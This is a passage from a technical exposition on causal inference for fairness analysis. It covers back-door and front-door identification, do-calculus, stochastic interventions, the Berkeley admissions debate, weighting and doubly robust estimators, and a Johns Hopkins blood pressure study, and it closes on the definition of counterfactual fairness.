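|---|---|---|
| Treated, bad outcome | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Treated, no bad outcome | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Untreated, bad outcome | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| Untreated, no bad outcome | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Bad-outcome rate if 62% get treatment at random | 0.364 | 0.369 |
| Bad-outcome rate if everyone gets treatment | 0.280 | 0.314 |
| Bad-outcome rate if nobody gets treatment | 0.500 | 0.459 |

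The models fit everything in the database equally well but give different values for every hypothetical rate in the table. The rate under the 62% rule is therefore not identifiable from treatment and outcome alone. Restoring the severity column would distinguish between the models. An experiment that assigned treatment randomly would too, because the bad-outcome rate among treated patients would be 0.280 under one model and 0.314 under the other.

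The gap between 0.364 and 0.369 is small only because two errors nearly cancel. The model with no confounder overstates the bad-outcome rate with treatment and understates it without treatment, and the overall rate under a rule that treats 62% of people combines the two errors.

### The back-door criterion

An analyst who knows that severity matters can ask for the missing column. With dozens of variables, it is less obvious which ones belong in the formula. The analyst can choose them by applying the back-door criterion to the causal graph.

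A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from Z to Y begins with an arrow pointing into Z, such as Z ← C → Y in the clinic. Such paths create an association between Z and Y that isn't an effect of Z. A set of covariates satisfies the criterion if

- no covariate in the set is an effect of Z, and
- the set blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

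Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A path with a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider or one of its effects opens it.

If the set satisfies the criterion, step 1 of the derivation holds. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, presents this as an advantage over assuming step 1 directly. Few people have clear intuitions about whether a potential outcome is independent of a treatment, but a doctor can say whether severity affects who gets treated. The graph still depends on such judgments, and the criterion can mislead if the graph is missing an arrow.

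*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* has an invented example in which confounding hides an effect completely. A school system dismisses 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year with low scores and 5.8% of those whose classes started with high scores. Neighborhood income affects both a class's starting level and the dismissal decision. The four dismissal rates are:

| Neighborhood | Low-scoring class | High-scoring class |
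|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1% | 2% |
| High income | 25% | 6.75% |

Each kind of neighborhood has half the schools. If every teacher had a low-scoring class, (1% + 25%) / 2 = 13% of teachers would therefore be dismissed, compared with 4.4% if every class were high-scoring. The raw rates match only because few teachers in high-income neighborhoods have low-scoring classes.

The criterion also explains why adjusting for every available variable is a mistake. It rules out adjusting for effects of treatment, such as later check-ups, but adjusting for some variables from before treatment can also bias the estimate. Suppose patients who live near the clinic and patients with a family history of the illness are both more likely to have a referral letter on file. Living nearby also makes treatment more likely, and family history makes a bad outcome more likely. The letter is then a collider. Among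 patients with a letter, those who live far away are more likely to have the family history, so adjusting for the letter creates a new association between treatment and outcome.

### The front-door case

Sometimes a rate is identifiable even though an important confounder is missing. Suppose the clinic's treatment works only by reducing inflammation. Let M=1 if a patient's inflammation subsides within a week. The graph is

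```
       severity (not recorded)
        ↙                  ↘
       Z  ─────→  M  ─────→  Y
```

Inflammation subsides in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, whatever their severity. Among severe patients, a bad outcome follows in 25% of cases if inflammation subsides and 85% if it doesn't. The corresponding figures for mild patients are 5% and 25%. These numbers reproduce every outcome rate in the original clinic table. Without the severity column, the database shows the following bad-outcome rates for group 1:

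| | Inflammation subsides | Inflammation persists |
|---|---|---|
| Treated (42% of the group) | 0.193 | 0.679 |
| Untreated (58% of the group) | 0.153 | 0.560 |

The analyst works out the effect of treatment in two parts. Severity doesn't confound treatment and inflammation, because the only path between them through severity has a collider at Y. Intervening on treatment would therefore produce the same shares as those recorded, 75% and 25%.

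Severity creates a back-door path from inflammation to outcome, M ← Z ← severity → Y, but adjusting for treatment blocks it. If inflammation subsided in everyone, the bad-outcome rate would be 0.42 × 0.193 + 0.58 × 0.153 = 0.17. If it persisted in everyone, the rate would be 0.42 × 0.679 + 0.58 × 0.560 = 0.61.

Combining the two parts gives the effect of treatment:

- everyone treated: 0.75 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.61 = 0.28
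- nobody treated: 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.61 = 0.50
- 62% treated at random: 0.62 × 0.28 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.364

These are the correct rates, and the calculation never uses severity. In general, within a group,

P(Y(z)=1) = Σ_m P(M=m | Z=z) × Σ_z′ P(Y=1 | M=m, Z=z′) × P(Z=z′).

Here z′ runs over the treatments people actually had. In Pearl's example, Z is smoking, M is tar in the lungs and Y is lung cancer. The hidden confounder is a gene that, according to the tobacco industry, causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. Measuring tar would let researchers estimate the effect of smoking from ordinary records, provided smoking causes cancer only through tar.

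That proviso is demanding, and so is the assumption that no hidden factor affects both Z and M. In the clinic, the latter means that severe and mild patients are equally likely to see their inflammation subside, which a doctor might well doubt. The method also requires a new form of positivity. It would fail if inflammation never subsided without treatment, because the entry for untreated patients whose inflammation subsides would be empty.

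### What the general results decide

The back-door and front-door formulas cover two patterns. For an arbitrary graph, Pearl's do-calculus offers three rules for rewriting an expression that contains interventions:

- An analyst may add or drop an observed variable that gives no further information about Y once the intervention is in place.
- An analyst may treat do(Z=z) as the plain observation Z=z if no open path connects Z and Y after deleting the arrows that leave Z.
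- An analyst may drop do(Z=z) if, in the simplest case, no open path connects Z and Y after deleting the arrows that enter Z.

If some sequence of these steps removes every "do", the result is a formula in observed rates. The front-door formula can be derived this way. But an analyst who fails to find a sequence might only have stopped too soon, and Pearl's paper described the rules only as "possibly complete".

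Two proofs from 2006 established that do-calculus is complete. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) shows that for every identifiable effect, some sequence of the three rules leads to a formula in observed quantities. Shpitser and Pearl published an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists, and showed that do-calculus and a version of Tian's earlier algorithm are complete in the same sense.

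Tian and Pearl's approach sorts the measured variables into components. Two variables share a component if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. The observed distribution splits into one factor for each component, and the algorithm checks whether the factors needed to answer the question can be computed from these. When severity is hidden, treatment Z and outcome Y share a component. If Z also acts directly on Y, Pearl notes that no general formula exists for a graph containing this pattern. In the front-door graph, Z directly affects only M, which has a component to itself, so the rate is identifiable.

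The algorithms take a graph and a list of measured variables, and either return a formula for the rate or establish that none exists. They do not test whether the graph is correct. A negative result relies only on the graph's assumptions, so adding others, such as a linear relation between treatment and outcome, can sometimes make the rate identifiable.

### Extending the results to stochastic interventions

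Most of this theory concerns fixed interventions, but fairness questions usually involve drawing Z at random from q. Pearl treats a stochastic rule as a mixture of fixed interventions, each applied with the probability that q gives it. To evaluate every rule of the form q(z|c), we then need the effect of do(Z=z) on each kind of person c. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that identifying the effects of fixed interventions is enough to evaluate policies.

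Identifying an effect for each kind of person can be harder than identifying it for the whole group. When severity is hidden and inflammation is recorded, the front-door formula gives 0.364 for the 62% rule, but the database does not determine the 0.336 that would result from treating by severity. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), also by Shpitser and Pearl, gives a complete graphical test for effects within observed subgroups.

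*A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) replaces the three rules with versions that handle stochastic interventions directly. One of its examples is a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%, so that the probability of smoking for each kind of young person is 0.1 times what it was. With age and other risk factors as the covariates, the new rules give the same formula as the three-step derivation for the clinic.

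The new rules are necessary because a policy can add arrows to the graph as well as remove them. In another of their examples, students currently seek tutoring according to their motivation, and a school plans to require it for students with low grades instead. Tutoring would then depend on grades, which did not directly influence it before. An analyst therefore has to check for open paths in both the old graph and the new one. Correa and Bareinboim report that an example published in 1995 omitted this check and reached a wrong conclusion.

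Their 2020 paper proves that the rules and the accompanying algorithm never give a wrong formula, but it leaves open whether the algorithm finds every formula that exists. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (2019), also theirs, had already proved a completeness result for stochastic interventions and purely observational data.

Stochastic interventions also make positivity easier to satisfy, because the analyst can choose a q that gives no weight to combinations that never occur. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists several families of such interventions and adopts Correa and Bareinboim's framework as a general one. In one family, the new rule multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by the same number. Doubling the odds in group 1 would treat 67% of severe cases and 46% of mild ones, for a bad-outcome rate of 0.362.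 If the clinic had never treated mild cases, doubling their odds of zero would leave them untreated, so the formula would not need the outcome rate for treated mild cases, which the records lack. But choosing a rule that avoids untested treatments changes the question, because the result does not show what would happen if the clinic began offering them.

### Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis

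All the Berkeley calculations so far assume that no unmeasured trait affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange with Bickel that Fairley and Mosteller printed in a 1977 book. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kruskal's example was an applicant's state of residence.

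A constructed case shows how much damage a trait of this kind could do. Two departments receive applications from equal numbers of in-state and out-of-state applicants of each sex. Their admission rates are:

| Department | In-state men | In-state women | Out-of-state men | Out-of-state women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Both departments put women at a disadvantage of 10 or 20 percentage points compared with men from the same place. Men choose a department without regard to residence, but in-state women all apply to department 1 and out-of-state women all apply to department 2. Department 1 then admits 60% of both men and women, and department 2 admits 30% of both, so records without residence would show no disadvantage for women in either department.

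The central formula also gives the wrong rate when it omits residence. If women chose departments as men do, without regard to residence, half the women from each place would apply to each department, and 30% would be admitted, not the 45% that the formula gives.

In 1975, Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women applying in the same discipline did not differ in any attribute that was a legitimate ground for admission. They noted that test scores and undergraduate grades could in principle be used to check this, but they saw enormous practical difficulties and relied on the assumption instead. In the constructed case, the assumption fails even though men and women in the whole applicant pool are alike. They differ within each department only because they chose departments differently.

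Most later work on causal fairness that uses the Berkeley example also assumes that there is no hidden confounder, according to Bhadane and colleagues. They dropped the assumption and tested whether the six-department data could rule out fair committees. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, then every department z must satisfy

Σ_y max_g P(Z=z, Y=y | G=g) ≤ 1.

The data satisfied this condition in every one of a million simulated draws of the underlying rates. Both fair and unfair committees could have produced such data, so Bhadane and colleagues call the question of fairness "undecidable".

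With these applications, the test could not have come out differently. A department's sum can't exceed its share of men's applications plus its share of women's, and the largest such total is 12.1% + 32.3% = 44.4%, for department C. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men who applied and none of the women. The result is correct if a hidden confounder can be arbitrarily strong, but the test doesn't measure how likely such a confounder is.

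The 51.6% estimate could be too high because the 133 women who applied to departments A and B may have been unusually well prepared for fields that few women entered. If women in the hypothetical population got into A and B at the men's rates of 62% and 63%, the estimate would be 44.3%, almost the same as the men's 44.5%. The finding that women would have overtaken men thus depends on those 133 being typical. That assumption matters less for the finding that women's different choice of departments accounts for most of the gap.

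### Questions that settle identifiability in practice

1. What changes, and what may the new distribution depend on? The records must contain Z and every covariate that q uses, and those covariates must come before Z. If the protected attribute itself is to change, the problem needs different assumptions.
2. Who or what determined Z in the data? The people who made the decisions can usually list their reasons. Any reason that also affects the outcome, directly or through something else, belongs in the graph.
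3. Do the measured covariates block every back-door path? If so, and if the answers to the remaining questions are satisfactory, the central formula applies.
4. If a confounder is missing, does a recorded mediator carry the whole effect of Z, free of hidden causes that it shares with Z? The front-door formula may then work. For any other graph, software based on the complete algorithms can find a formula or establish that there is none.
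5. Does every value of Z that q uses occur among people of the same kind in the same group? If not, the analyst can choose a q that avoids the empty combinations, or justify borrowing rates from another group.
6. Would a given value of Z mean the same thing in the hypothetical population as it does in the records? A shorter treatment or a newly opened department may need a category of its own.
7. Would outcome rates hold if many people changed at once? Contagion and fixed numbers of places are the commonest reasons why they would not.
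8. How did people come to be in the records? If the outcome, or something related to it, affected who was included, even the observed rates may be wrong for the population of interest.

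## Estimating the rate: standardization, weighting and combined methods

Group 1 at the clinic contains only four kinds of patient, so an analyst can read every outcome rate in the central formula from a table. Real records may hold dozens of covariates, with one patient or none for most combinations of values. The analyst then has to estimate parts of the formula with statistical models, and the methods differ in which parts they model. The calculations below all estimate the bad-outcome rate group 1 would have if the clinic treated its members at group 0's rates for each severity (80% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones).

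### Standardization

Standardization uses a model of the outcome, m(z,c), which gives the bad-outcome rate for group 1 patients with treatment z and severity c. The analyst averages these rates over the new distribution for each patient and then averages over the n patients in the group:

rate = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_z q(z|c_i) × m(z, c_i).

For the clinic, this is the calculation that already gave 0.336, with each severe patient contributing 0.46 and each mild patient 0.15.

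The analyst doesn't need to know how the clinic currently chooses whom to treat, but any error in the outcome model directly affects the estimate. For example, if the model ignores severity, it gives every treated patient a rate of 0.314 and every untreated patient 0.459. Group 0's practice would treat 680 of the 1,000 people in group 1, so the estimate becomes 0.68 × 0.314 + 0.32 × 0.459 = 0.360.

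A regression also produces predictions for kinds of patient who never appear in the data. If the clinic had treated no mild cases in group 1, the software would still return a prediction for them, and the output would not show that it was an extrapolation.

### Weighting

Weighting needs no outcome model. The analyst keeps the outcomes that patients actually had and changes how much each patient counts:

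rate = (1/n) Σ_i w_i × y_i, with w_i = q(z_i|c_i) / P(z_i|c_i, G=1).

The weight is the probability of the patient's treatment under the new rule divided by its probability under the clinic's current practice.

| Group 1 patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Bad outcomes | Weighted bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 300 | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.60 | 480 | 120 | 192 |
| Severe, untreated | 300 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 | 120 | 210 | 84 |
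| Mild, treated | 120 | 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 | 200 | 12 | 20 |
| Mild, untreated | 280 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 200 | 56 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 398 | 336 |

Weighting turns the 398 observed bad outcomes into 336, or 0.336 per person. It requires no knowledge of how severity affects outcomes, but it does require correct treatment probabilities. An analyst who assumed that the clinic treats 42% of group 1 regardless of severity would get 0.364. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, as many analysts do, would lower this estimate to 0.343.

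In the clinic, standardization and weighting give exactly the same answer because each uses a separate rate for every kind of patient. When models replace the table, the two methods can disagree, which is a sign that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both methods would give the same wrong answer if the records lacked a confounder.

### Combining the two

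A doubly robust estimator begins with standardization and then uses the weights to correct it:

rate = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_z q(z|c_i) × m(z, c_i) + w_i × (y_i − m(z_i, c_i)) ].

The last bracket is a residual, the difference between a patient's actual outcome and the model's prediction. The outcome model that ignores severity gives an estimate of 0.360. It predicts 94.3 bad outcomes among the 300 severe patients who got treatment, but there were 120. The shortfall of 25.7, weighted by 1.6, adds 41.1 bad outcomes. The correction for severe untreated patients adds 29.0. The model predicts too many bad outcomes among mild patients, so the corrections subtract 42.9 for those who got treatment and 51.7 for those who did not. The four corrections sum to −24.5 per 1,000 people, which brings the estimate from 0.360 back to 0.336.

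If the outcome model is right, the residuals average zero for every kind of patient, so the correction doesn't bias the estimate even when the weights are wrong. The table gives the doubly robust estimate for each combination.

| | Treatment probabilities by severity | Treatment probabilities ignoring severity |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model with severity | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Outcome model ignoring severity | 0.336 | 0.341 |

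Even with both models wrong, the estimate is only 0.005 too high, whereas standardization and unnormalized weighting are off by 0.024 and 0.028. The remaining error is a sum of terms, each an error in a treatment probability times an error in an outcome rate, so two moderate errors tend to produce a small one. *Semiparametric Inference for Functional Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proves an exact identity of this kind for a related estimator that compares changes over time. The terms can still add up to a large error if both models are badly wrong for the same patients.

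An analyst can get the same protection by fitting the outcome model to weighted data. In the weighted table, 212 of 680 treated patients and 124 of 320 untreated patients had bad outcomes, for rates of 0.312 and 0.388. Averaging these under the new rule gives 0.68 × 0.312 + 0.32 × 0.388 = 0.336, even though the model still ignores severity. This works for any regression whose average prediction equals the average outcome in the data used to fit it, a property Jackson and colleagues call mean recovery. Linear and logistic regression have this property when they include an intercept.

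### When the new distribution is hard to model

Double robustness does not protect against errors in q. If the analyst ignored severity when estimating group 0's treatment practice, q would be 62% for everyone, and all three methods would return 0.364, the correct rate for a hypothetical population in which every patient has a 62% chance of treatment regardless of severity. In the clinic, this mistake is easy to avoid because treatment is either given or withheld. If Z were a dose, or several treatments at once, the analyst would have to model the whole distribution of doses or treatment combinations for each kind of patient.

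One way to avoid this is to predict which group a patient belongs to instead of which treatment they receive. Among severe treated patients, the odds of belonging to group 0 rather than group 1 are 320 to 300. Among all severe patients, they are 400 to 600. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1.6, the weight for severe treated patients, and the same calculation reproduces the other three weights. An ordinary logistic regression can estimate these odds even if Z is continuous.

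*Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2020) uses a similar method for policies that modify each person's existing treatment. The analyst duplicates every record, keeps the actual treatment on one copy and records the new treatment on the other, then trains a classifier to tell the copies apart. For the clinic's 600 severe patients, 300 of the original copies and 480 of the new ones would be marked as treated, so the odds that a treated copy is a new one are again 1.6.

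The group-membership method runs into trouble when some covariates are needed to control confounding but are not fair reasons for treatment. Suppose that insurance affects both treatment and outcomes. The top of the weight, q, must then ignore insurance, while the bottom must include it, and a simple ratio of group odds no longer gives the weight. Jackson and colleagues solve this with what they call bridging estimators, which use an artificial sample to connect the two groups. In the version they recommend for routine use, "N-bridging" (N stands for the non-allowable covariates, here insurance), the steps are:

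1. Copy group 0's records, keeping treatment and severity but deleting insurance.
2. Fill in insurance with values found in group 1, either by making one copy for each value or by drawing values at random. In this sample, treatment depends on severity as it does in group 0 and has nothing to do with insurance.
3. Fit an outcome model to group 1's real records, using treatment, severity and insurance, and predict an outcome for every artificial record.
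4. Within the artificial sample, regress those predictions on severity and insurance. This gives the expected outcome for each kind of patient under group 0's treatment practice.
5. Average the result over the real patients in group 1.

In the clinic example, where the data have no insurance column, step 4 averages 320 predictions of 0.4 and 80 of 0.7 for severe cases, which gives 0.46. It gives 0.15 for mild cases, and step 5 gives 0.336. Because group 0's records already contain the right mixture of treated and untreated patients, the analyst never models the probability of treatment.

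If some covariates are fair reasons for differences in outcomes, a further regression adjusts the estimate to the standard population. Jackson and colleagues also attach weights to each regression, so that each step gives the right result if either its regression or its weights are correct. With three steps, 2³ = 8 combinations of correct regressions and weights give the right result. The corresponding estimator that models treatment directly has four, all of which require a correct model of q. "Z-bridging", which copies group 1's records and assigns treatment values instead, has sixteen but requires more regressions.

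Jackson and colleagues also extend the Oaxaca–Blinder method to account for fair reasons for treatment. For the clinic, the method multiplies the regression slope of −0.228 by the 26-point increase in treatment, giving 0.398 − 0.228 × 0.26 = 0.339. This is close to 0.336, even though the method uses the same slope for both severities.

### When only summary statistics are available

Bridging requires individual records from the group whose practice the analyst is copying. Privacy rules often make these records unavailable, so the analyst has only published averages and percentages. Suppose a health authority describes the hypothetical population for group 1 only as 60% severe and 68% treated, without breaking treatment down by severity.

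Entropy balancing finds the weights closest to equal that reproduce the published figures. It chooses shares p_i that minimize Σ_i n p_i × log(n p_i), where the shares must add up to 1 and the weighted averages must match the published ones. For the clinic, the weights imply that about 75% of severe cases and 57% of mild ones are treated, which gives a bad-outcome rate of 0.341. This rate is wrong even though the weights match both published figures, because many ways of dividing treatment between severe and mild cases are consistent with 68% overall. If the authority also published that 48% of the population is both severe and treated, entropy balancing would recover the original weights and the correct rate of 0.336.

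*Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) states that, for the method to work, either the expected outcome or the logarithm of the correct weight must be a linear function of the characteristics whose averages are available. The two-figure version of the clinic problem meets neither condition, because treatment helps severe patients more and the new rule increases treatment by a different factor at each severity.

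One proposed method lets the analyst choose the form of the weights separately from the averages that the weighted data must match. The weights can then include an interaction, such as one between tumor size and age, that the published figures don't report. The number of unknown parameters can't exceed the number of published figures by more than one. If there are more published figures than the weight model needs, the analyst can use the extra ones to test the model statistically. The method also allows for sampling error in the published figures.

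In the hardest of the four simulated scenarios, with 1,000 people in each population and a continuous outcome, 95% intervals from entropy balancing contained the true value 66% of the time. Intervals from the new method contained it 95% of the time when the weights had the correct form. When the form was wrong, the two methods had similar biases.

Sheng and colleagues used individual records from US breast cancer registries for 3,140 patients from higher-income areas, diagnosed in 2010, to estimate mortality among 1,395 patients from lower-income areas, diagnosed in 2015. The method used only summary statistics for the second population, but its actual mortality was known, so they could check the estimate, which is rarely possible. Entropy balancing moved the estimate closer to the actual figures, but a gap remained. Adding an interaction between tumor size and age brought the estimate close,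 with the actual figures inside the 95% intervals. The test had rejected two other interactions (p < 0.01) but not this one (p = 0.26).

Both methods assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same mortality in both populations. A fairness analyst would question this assumption, since patients in poorer areas may receive worse care. Here the estimates agree with the actual mortality, which is reassuring, but this check is impossible when the population is hypothetical.

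### Extreme weights and other warning signs

A weight becomes extreme when the new rule often assigns a treatment that the clinic rarely gave to similar patients. Suppose the clinic had treated only 4 of group 1's 400 mild cases. Each of the four would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so together they would represent 200 people. The estimated rate would be 0.316 if none of them had a bad outcome and 0.366 if one did, so the estimate depends on what happened to four people even though positivity holds.

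A common summary of the damage is the effective sample size,

(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²,

which is roughly how many equally weighted people would give the same precision. It is 774 for the clinic's 1,000 patients and would fall to about 92 if only four mild patients had received treatment. For the Berkeley estimate of 51.6%, it is about 362 of the 1,835 women, mainly because of the 25 who applied to department B. The formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide. The true loss of precision also depends on how much outcomes vary among the heavily weighted people.

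Analysts often cap large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but moves it away from the stated rule, because the four mild patients would no longer represent the 200 that the rule treats. Choosing a q that treats fewer mild cases would at least make it explicit that the question has changed.

Jackson and colleagues recommend checking that the weights average 1 in the group they apply to, and that the weighted distribution of covariates and treatment matches its target. The table shows both checks for the clinic.

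| Check | Target | Correct weights | Weights ignoring severity in current practice | Every weight equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Share with severe illness | 60% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Treated, among severe | 80% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Treated, among mild | 50% | 50% | 37% | 30% |

The last column shows why it is not enough to check that the weights average 1. Its weights pass that check but leave treatment unchanged.

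Another check tests the model of q. The analyst fits a working outcome model to group 0, replaces the group's treatments with random draws from the fitted q, and compares the average prediction with group 0's observed bad-outcome rate. With q wrongly set at 62% for everyone, the average prediction is 0.288 instead of 0.274, so the check detects the error. It would miss the error if the working model also left out severity, because the average would then be exactly 0.274. The working model therefore needs to include any covariate that the model of q might have handled badly.

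Analysts can check the weights before they calculate the hypothetical rate. This makes it harder to keep adjusting the models until the answer looks right.

### Machine learning and sample splitting

Flexible machine learning models can capture patterns that a simple regression would miss, but they can also fit noise in the data. In the extreme case, an outcome model fits every patient's result exactly. All the residuals are then zero, so the doubly robust correction is also zero, even though the overfitted model needs correcting.

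Cross-fitting prevents this by fitting the models used for each patient on other patients' records. The analyst randomly divides the records into, say, five "folds", fits the outcome and treatment models on four of them, and uses those models to calculate predictions and weights for the fifth. The analyst repeats this for each fold, then averages the doubly robust contributions over all the patients. Plečko and Bareinboim describe this procedure for fairness analysis, call it double machine learning, and credit it to a 2018 paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues. When one regression uses another's predictions as its outcome, they split the training records again so that the two regressions are fitted on different people.

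The errors of machine learning models often shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the data grow. This need not make the doubly robust estimate converge slowly, because it depends on products of these errors. If each model's error falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, the product falls in inverse proportion to the square root, which is as fast as sampling error. *Doubly Robust Estimation under Covariate-Induced Dependent Left Truncation* (2022) calls this property "rate double robustness" and establishes it for a cross-fitted estimator of survival times.

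The random division into folds adds noise, so two analysts with the same data and code can get different estimates. Repeating the division many times and reporting the median reduces this variation. Jackson and colleagues describe the sensitivity to random seeds, the best number of folds and performance in small samples as open research questions. They leave machine learning out of their own estimators for now.

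### Uncertainty and the bootstrap

The bootstrap measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. The analyst draws patients at random from the records, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original, and then repeats the entire calculation. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The analyst must re-estimate the weights, the outcome model and q in every repetition, since all of them come from data.

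For the clinic, the estimated rate of 0.336 has a standard error of about 0.017 and an interval from 0.303 to 0.369. The reduction from 0.398 to 0.336 is estimated more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.009 and an interval from 0.044 to 0.080, because both rates come from the same patients and much of the sampling error cancels out. Treating the rates as independent would give a standard error of 0.023. The analyst should therefore calculate the reduction in each repetition rather than compare the two rates' separate intervals.

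If patients appear in the data more than once, the analyst should draw patients at random and include all of each drawn patient's visits. Drawing visits separately would treat repeated measurements of one person as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

### How the estimators performed in a simulation

Jackson and colleagues tested their estimators on artificial data modeled on a US health survey and the clinical literature. The outcome was blood pressure after a decision about whether to step up treatment, and the population was large enough to calculate the true answer. They generated 1,000 datasets of 500 people and another 1,000 of 5,000 people. The table gives results for uncontrolled blood pressure in the larger datasets, where the true hypothetical rate was 24.5%. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate.

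| Estimator | Bias, good models | Coverage, good models | Bias, all models wrong | Coverage, all models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Oaxaca–Blinder | 1.4 points | 72% | 4.4 points | 1% |
| Weighting with a model of treatment | 0.1 | 96% | 4.4 | 1% |
| N-bridging with weighted regressions | 0.1 | 95% | 4.2 | 1% |

With good models, the flexible estimators performed similarly with 5,000 people but differed more clearly with 500. When the outcome was blood pressure itself, weighting with a model of treatment had a standard error of 1.65 mm Hg, compared with 0.87 for weighting by N-bridging and 0.82 for N-bridging with weighted regressions. N-bridging did best within each class of estimator, and the weighted-regression versions of both bridging methods did best overall. Weighted regression was also robust, as the theory predicts. With 5,000 people and at least one correct component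 at each step, the N-bridging version's intervals covered the truth 94% to 96% of the time.

The "all models wrong" columns show that "multiply robust" estimators can still fail. Every estimator failed when the models left out interactions, curved relationships and several important covariates. More data didn't help. For N-bridging with weighted regressions, coverage fell from 75% with 500 people to 1% with 5,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. An analyst who lacks a covariate usually lacks it for every model, so this kind of failure is probably more common in practice than a single wrong model.

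### Blood pressure treatment at Johns Hopkins

Jackson and colleagues then applied the estimators to 79,898 visits by 25,287 patients at Johns Hopkins Community Physicians, a primary care network, from 2018 to 2022. All the patients had diagnosed hypertension, a high reading at the current visit and at least two earlier visits with high readings in the past year. The changed variable was whether a doctor stepped up treatment within two weeks by starting a drug, raising a dose or adding another class of drug. The outcome was uncontrolled blood pressure (at least 140 systolic or 90 diastolic) about six months later.

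The analysis took its fair reasons for treatment decisions from Jackson's earlier blood pressure example and added existing medication, body mass index and conditions such as kidney disease. It used insurance, neighborhood deprivation and the number of earlier visits only to control confounding. Black patients were group 1 and supplied the standard population.

After these adjustments, doctors stepped up treatment for Black patients 1.9 percentage points less often than for white patients (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7). Six months later, 53% of Black patients and 48% of white patients had uncontrolled blood pressure, a gap of 5.5 points before rounding (4.3 to 6.6) that equalizing treatment decisions would barely have changed.

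| Estimator | Uncontrolled, Black patients, after equalizing | Change in the gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Oaxaca–Blinder | 53.5% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Weighting with a model of treatment | 53.2% | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) |
| Weighted regressions with a model of treatment | 53.3% | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |
| N-bridging with weighted regressions | 53.4% | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |

The largest weight was 24.3 when the weights came from a model of treatment but only 1.7 with N-bridging, even though both sets of weights estimate the same quantity. This probably explains much of the difference in interval width. Patients averaged about three visits each, so the bootstrap resampled patients rather than individual visits.

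The intervals are narrow enough to exclude a large effect, so the small estimates are not just a result of imprecision. None of the thirteen estimators has an interval that includes a reduction of more than 0.6 points, about a ninth of the gap. A simple calculation also gives a small effect. If stepping up treatment brought blood pressure under control in 10 more patients out of every 100, removing a 1.9-point difference in treatment would reduce the gap by about 0.2 points. In the constructed clinic, by contrast, equal treatment halved the gap because it raised group 1's treatment rate by 26 points.

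A health system can use this finding to decide where to look next, because most of the gap among these patients must come from something other than unequal decisions to step up treatment at such visits. Stepping up treatment more often for everyone might still improve control in both groups.

The estimate assumes no unmeasured confounding, but doctors may well step up treatment for patients whose blood pressure they expect to stay high for reasons that aren't in the records. That would make treatment look less effective than it is. The small difference in treatment limits how much this bias could affect the estimate. Even if stepping up treatment controlled blood pressure in 30 more patients per 100, the gap would shrink by only about 0.6 points. This calculation ignores any benefit from redistributing treatment among Black patients with different insurance or from different neighborhoods.

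Some patients had no follow-up reading, so Jackson and colleagues gave more weight to similar patients who had one. They assumed that patients with and without a reading had the same outcomes on average, given their group, treatment and recorded characteristics. Some weights were close to 10, so a few patients stood in for many others.

The analysis also treats current blood pressure and medication as fair grounds for the next decision, even if they reflect years of undertreatment. It leaves out people who rarely see a doctor, because patients needed several recent visits to qualify. The result is evidence about one decision among people already receiving regular care. An analysis of access to care, or of treatment over many years, could give a different result.

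## Changing the protected attribute itself

The earlier hypothetical populations involved changing something that happens to people, such as treatment or the choice of department. Complaints of discrimination often involve changing the protected attribute G itself, as when a rejected woman asks whether Berkeley would have admitted her if she had been a man. Changing G may also change anything that depends on it, including where she applied. Y(1) is now the outcome a person would have in group 1, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have in group 0.

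### The definition of counterfactual fairness

In 2017, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a criterion for predictions. Let Ŷ be the prediction, C the recorded characteristics that group membership does not affect, and M the mediators, which it may affect. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(g)=y | G=g, C=c, M=m) = P(Ŷ(g′)=y | G=g, C=c, M=m)

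for every prediction y, every combination of recorded characteristics and every pair of groups g and g′. Both sides concern the same people. The left side gives their predictions as things are, and the right side gives the predictions they would have received as members of the other group. An analyst can apply the same test to a decision, such as admission.

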